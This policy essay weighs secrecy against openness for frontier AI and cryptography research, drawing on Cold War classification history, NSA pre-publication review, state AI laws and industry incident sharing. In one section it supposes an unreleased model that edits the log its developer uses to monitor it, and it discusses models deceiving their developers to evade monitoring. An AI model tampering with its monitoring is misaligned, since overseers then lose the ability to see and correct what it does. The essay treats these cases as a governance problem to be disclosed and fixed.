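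In AI, the government has reportedly pushed the other way. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work on breaking encryption to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. A small team has fewer people who could leak the work to China or notice a mistake in it. The security clearances the NSA is considering would shrink the team further. According to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff.

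Even with complete internal freedom, a company needs outsiders to expose a blind spot that all its employees share.

### Secrets with an end date

The Defense Science Board's 1970 task force wanted to open most research and protect mainly the details of production. It expected that if there were only about a tenth as much classified technical information, officials could think harder about each item and enforce the rules more strictly.

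The task force also wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Anyone classifying a document would have to justify the decision in writing and set a date for release, normally within one to five years. They would have to weigh the harm of helping a rival against the benefit of faster progress at home. Extending the date would require clear evidence that circumstances had changed. The Pentagon would also review everything it had already classified, ideally within two years.

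Presidents set time limits on secrecy, but longer ones than the task force had proposed. Richard Nixon's 1972 order generally released secrets after six to ten years, depending on their level, and Jimmy Carter's 1978 order made six years the norm. Ronald Reagan dropped the fixed limits in 1982, and later orders restored them, usually at ten years with exceptions for up to 25. The government never tried to cut the amount of classified information by anything close to 90 per cent, so nobody knows whether the task force's estimate was right.

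Automatic declassification dates matter because courts seldom force an agency to release a secret. Quist reports that, as of 1986, no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a ruling against an agency's claim that documents were classified. He found one such decision after that, against the FBI in 1995.

An AI company could apply the same idea by guarding its model weights indefinitely and publishing a training method after a fixed period, or once it had retired the model built with that method. No major developer has committed to such a schedule. The task force's boundary between research and production is also harder to draw in AI. In weapons work, it usually took years and large sums to turn an idea into a finished design. An AI company may put a new training method into a product within months, so the same document can contain both basic research and a manufacturing secret.

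### An open zone for basic research

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. In August 1982 the Defense Department had about 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an engineering conference in San Diego shortly before their authors were due to present them. The National Academy of Sciences had already asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem.

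The Corson report, published that September, found that a great deal of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but very little of it through open science. The panel had received classified briefings from the intelligence agencies, so its evidence did not come only from universities. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, much as Ridenour had in 1945, and recommended leaving most university research unrestricted. Where secrecy was justified, the panel said, the government should classify the work openly instead of using informal pressure.

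Between these two groups the panel left a small grey area, for research that met all of four conditions:

- The technology was developing quickly, and little time passed between basic science and its application.
- It had identifiable military uses, or involved techniques of production.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources controlled the information equally well.

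For government-funded research of this kind, the panel suggested that authors send a manuscript to the sponsoring agency and a journal at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to ask for changes but could not order them unless it classified the work.

In September 1985 President Reagan adopted the main principle in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It said that the results of "fundamental research" should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that when federally funded research needed protection, the government should control it by classifying it. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations both reaffirmed the principle, but universities complained after 2001 that agencies were getting around it by writing restrictions on unclassified results into their contracts.

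The directive does little to open frontier AI, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. It limits what the government may restrict but does not require companies to publish. Still, the Corson panel's four conditions are a useful test for the NSA's proposals on cryptography. AI research on breaking codes clearly meets the first two and probably the third. The fourth is doubtful, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones and nobody outside China can be sure what its researchers have found.

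A company could create its own open zone by publishing its safety research and keeping secret what makes its models more capable. Companies already publish some safety work. But safety and capability research overlap, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

### Review before publication

The NSA has asked to see cryptography research before. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew it within months, after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that academics might accept. At his request the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a group of academics and an NSA lawyer.

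In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography before publishing them. If the agency asked an author to change or withhold something, it would explain as much as it could, and a small advisory committee could consider disputes. The author was free to refuse. Davida, the only member to dissent, thought the scheme unnecessary and feared it would damage research.

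Many researchers at first sent their papers to the NSA for review before publication. By most accounts the agency objected to very few, and the practice gradually faded. In the best-known dispute, the review did not stop publication. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers written by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, and agreed to withhold it when the agency objected. Somebody with a copy passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The paper was officially published the next year. In 1991 Biham and Shamir broke a version of one of the ciphers with differential cryptanalysis, a method the NSA had known since the 1970s. Publication had exposed a weakness that the agency could probably have found but had reason not to explain.

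The NSA is now considering a requirement to see significant AI-assisted findings first. Castro (2026) opposes this in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. He points out that the NSA secretly influenced a government standard for generating cryptographic keys. NIST, which issued the standard, withdrew it after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. An agency that both breaks and protects codes may have reasons to leave a weakness unfixed. The same conflict existed in 1981, but a university author could ignore the NSA then. An AI company that needs the government's goodwill may find it harder to refuse.

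Reviewers can come from outside government. On 16 November 2026, two weeks before announcing its theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, Anthropic shared the attack with several outside cryptographers from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) describes CIRG's role as advising researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects.

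CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on 30 November, the day of the announcement, so readers got an independent judgement along with the company's claim. The reviewers explained that the attack mattered mainly in theory and that organisations should carry on replacing their old encryption. They also told users of the new standards to choose the highest security level they could.

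Outsiders can check some results more easily than others. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, compares two attacks that Anthropic published in July. One broke a weakened version of the signature scheme HAWK in a few hours, so anyone could run the code and see whether it worked. The other slightly sped up an attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. A computer can check a proof of such a claim, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement.

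### Reviewers with access to the secret

A company or government that will not publish its research can still let a few outsiders examine it. The Clipper chip shows that the value of such a review depends heavily on what the outsiders are allowed to see. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed this encryption chip, which would let the government decrypt messages with keys held by two agencies. The chip's cipher was classified, so the government invited five outside cryptographers to study it. That July they reported no significant risk that someone could break the cipher through a shortcut. After the NSA declassified it in 1998, researchers around the world attacked it and initially broke only shortened versions, so the five seem to have been right.

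But their report covered only the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T who had a prototype device, found that users could keep the encryption while defeating the government's means of access. The administration eventually abandoned the plan. Castro reasonably treats Blaze's discovery as a case for open research, but it also supports letting cleared reviewers examine the whole system instead of one part.

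The Federation of American Scientists proposed something similar in October 2026 for the government's classified test of AI hacking ability. The Defense Department would choose assessors from among the federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for one part of the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The assessors would review the standards used to test models, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model.

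These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and existing government contracts, so they could start fairly soon. They take no money from AI developers. But they depend on the government, and the Institute for Defense Analyses has long done research for the NSA, the agency whose work it would check. JASON's loss of its Pentagon contract in 2019 shows the risk of advisers relying on one sponsor. Choosing two or more centres with different sponsors would help. The alternatives are limited, since VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models.

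Outside evaluators depend on AI developers for access. OpenAI and Anthropic both limited what METR could see or publish, and a company can also decline to invite evaluators at all.

### What state laws require

Some states have begun to require outside oversight that was previously voluntary. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement is one of the few rules that apply to models a company never releases.

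The public will not see most of the information that office receives. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries. In the documents they publish, companies may remove trade secrets and details that could harm security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

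| State law | In force | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The public sees safety frameworks. State officials receive incident reports within 15 days and summaries of internal risks |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The public sees safety frameworks. State officials receive incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors examine large developers every year |

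The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026 that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. No audit has happened yet. An auditor with a legal right of access depends less on the company's goodwill than METR does. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies usually do for financial audits, it may favour one that asks few questions. The law's effect will also depend on whether auditors only check that a company followed its own framework or judge the framework itself.

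SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep the person who used it informed. The law may not protect an engineer on another team who finds the same danger, or anyone who goes to a journalist.

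With a channel to the government that didn't require his director's approval, Roy Woodruff could have sent his written warnings about the X-ray laser. But such a channel only helps if the person who receives the warning understands it. A state emergency office may not have anyone who can judge whether an unreleased model is deceiving its monitors.

### Rivals that share their accidents

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, where the staff had never received a warning from an earlier incident at another plant. INPO collects reports of incidents, works out which ones matter to other plants and tells their operators what to do. Teams that include engineers from other companies also inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but chief executives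 hear how their plants compare with others, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

Unplanned shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but federal regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience. The system still missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck open in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, a kind of corrosion the industry had known about for years.

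INPO's members share bad news partly because they depend on one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other", since a serious accident at one plant could close all of them. When INPO began, most also had local monopolies, so they did not compete for customers. The federal regulator could act if a company ignored INPO's advice, but the public could be denied INPO's incident reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them from a campaign group, on the grounds that the operators had supplied them voluntarily and would not normally release them.

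AI developers have the beginnings of such a system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and both published their findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic share findings from joint safety evaluation* (2025) lists the subjects tested, including deception and other misaligned behaviour, invented facts, and resistance to users who try to get around safeguards. The models were already public, so the exercise did not show whether either company would let a rival examine an internal one.

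Competition discourages AI companies from sharing incident reports more than it did electricity companies. A detailed incident report may show a rival how a model was trained, and a company that admits a fault may lose customers. A central body could remove such details before passing a report on, as INPO can, and METR has already handled private information from four competing developers. AI companies also have some of the same motive to cooperate as INPO's members, since a disaster caused by one would probably bring restrictions on all of them.

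### One flaw under four sets of rules

Suppose a safety researcher discovers a flaw in a company's unreleased model. During long programming tasks, the model sometimes edits the log that the company uses to monitor it. Hundreds of the company's engineers already rely on the model. The table shows who would probably learn about the flaw, assuming that delayed publication means telling other developers privately and publishing after 90 days.

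| Rule | First week | After three months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | The researcher, some managers and the monitoring team | Perhaps the engineers who use the model | Nobody else, unless there is a leak or an accident |
| Cleared outside review | The same people and a few reviewers | The agency that appointed the reviewers | The public, if the company and agency approve a summary |
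| Delayed publication | The company and a few invited experts | Rival developers, then everyone | Everyone, including researchers who have repeated the test |
| Full openness | Everyone | Researchers who have repeated the test | Researchers who have tested proposed fixes |

Under full secrecy, the company may still fix the flaw quickly, because it has good reasons to want an accurate log. But managers might decide the flaw is minor, and nobody could contradict them. If cleared reviewers had access, they could, but engineers at a rival company whose model has the same flaw might never hear from them.

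California's law would change the first row only in some cases. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the company would then have 15 days to tell the state. But the law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. If the researcher found the flaw that way, the company might not have to tell anyone outside until its next summary of internal risks, and then only if its assessment covered the flaw.

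Delayed publication looks best for this flaw. Outsiders cannot reach the model, so publishing gives them little to exploit, and it would warn rivals whose models may have the same flaw. A ninety-day delay gives the company time to repair its monitoring and test the repair. Publishing immediately would warn rivals sooner, but a hurried report might be wrong. Even a delayed report could end up in the training data of later models, which might learn from it how to evade monitoring, so the published version might have to leave out the exact method.

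But if the flaw let anyone who knew about it take control of a product with a billion users, full openness would be reckless until the company had fixed it.

### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

Even the Defense Science Board's task force, which wanted to release most secrets, thought it essential to restrict information about major weaknesses in working systems until somebody had fixed them. It added that the restriction must not stop people from recognising or fixing the problem. Secrecy around the American nuclear weapons that kept known safety problems for more than a decade would have failed this test.

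Software researchers routinely make the same compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The deadline pressures manufacturers that would rather do nothing.

How long secrecy remains useful depends on how soon somebody else finds the weakness. If others take m months on average to find it, with a constant chance at any time, and the repair takes f months, the chance that they find it before the repair is finished is

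$$1-e^{-f/m}$$

Secrecy cannot replace a quick repair, because somebody else may find the flaw first. If rediscovery takes a year on average, the chance of this is 22 per cent when the repair takes three months and 95 per cent when it takes three years. If rediscovery takes 16 years, as it did for differential cryptanalysis, the chance over three years is only 17 per cent. These figures overstate the danger, since the first person to rediscover a flaw may be a friendly researcher.

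Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July 2026, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, because neither affected a system in use. But Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the weaknesses that affect encryption people use now. Many organisations will take years to replace that encryption, so a 90-day disclosure deadline would be too short.

The government has met at least part of the task force's condition by pressing for repairs. The 2 December joint statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA cites a June executive order meant to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. But secrecy is hindering the repairs. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the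 mathematical assumptions behind them.

Officials could name the affected standards while keeping the methods secret. Organisations could then replace the most vulnerable systems first, and outside cryptographers could look for temporary protections. Attackers would also know where to concentrate, which matters more when two companies have already shown that AI can find the weaknesses. If officials consider this risk too great, they could at least show the details to a group of independent cryptographers, as Anthropic did with its other attack, and set a date for reconsidering the decision. A reasonable deadline would be 2029, Google's target for replacing the old encryption.
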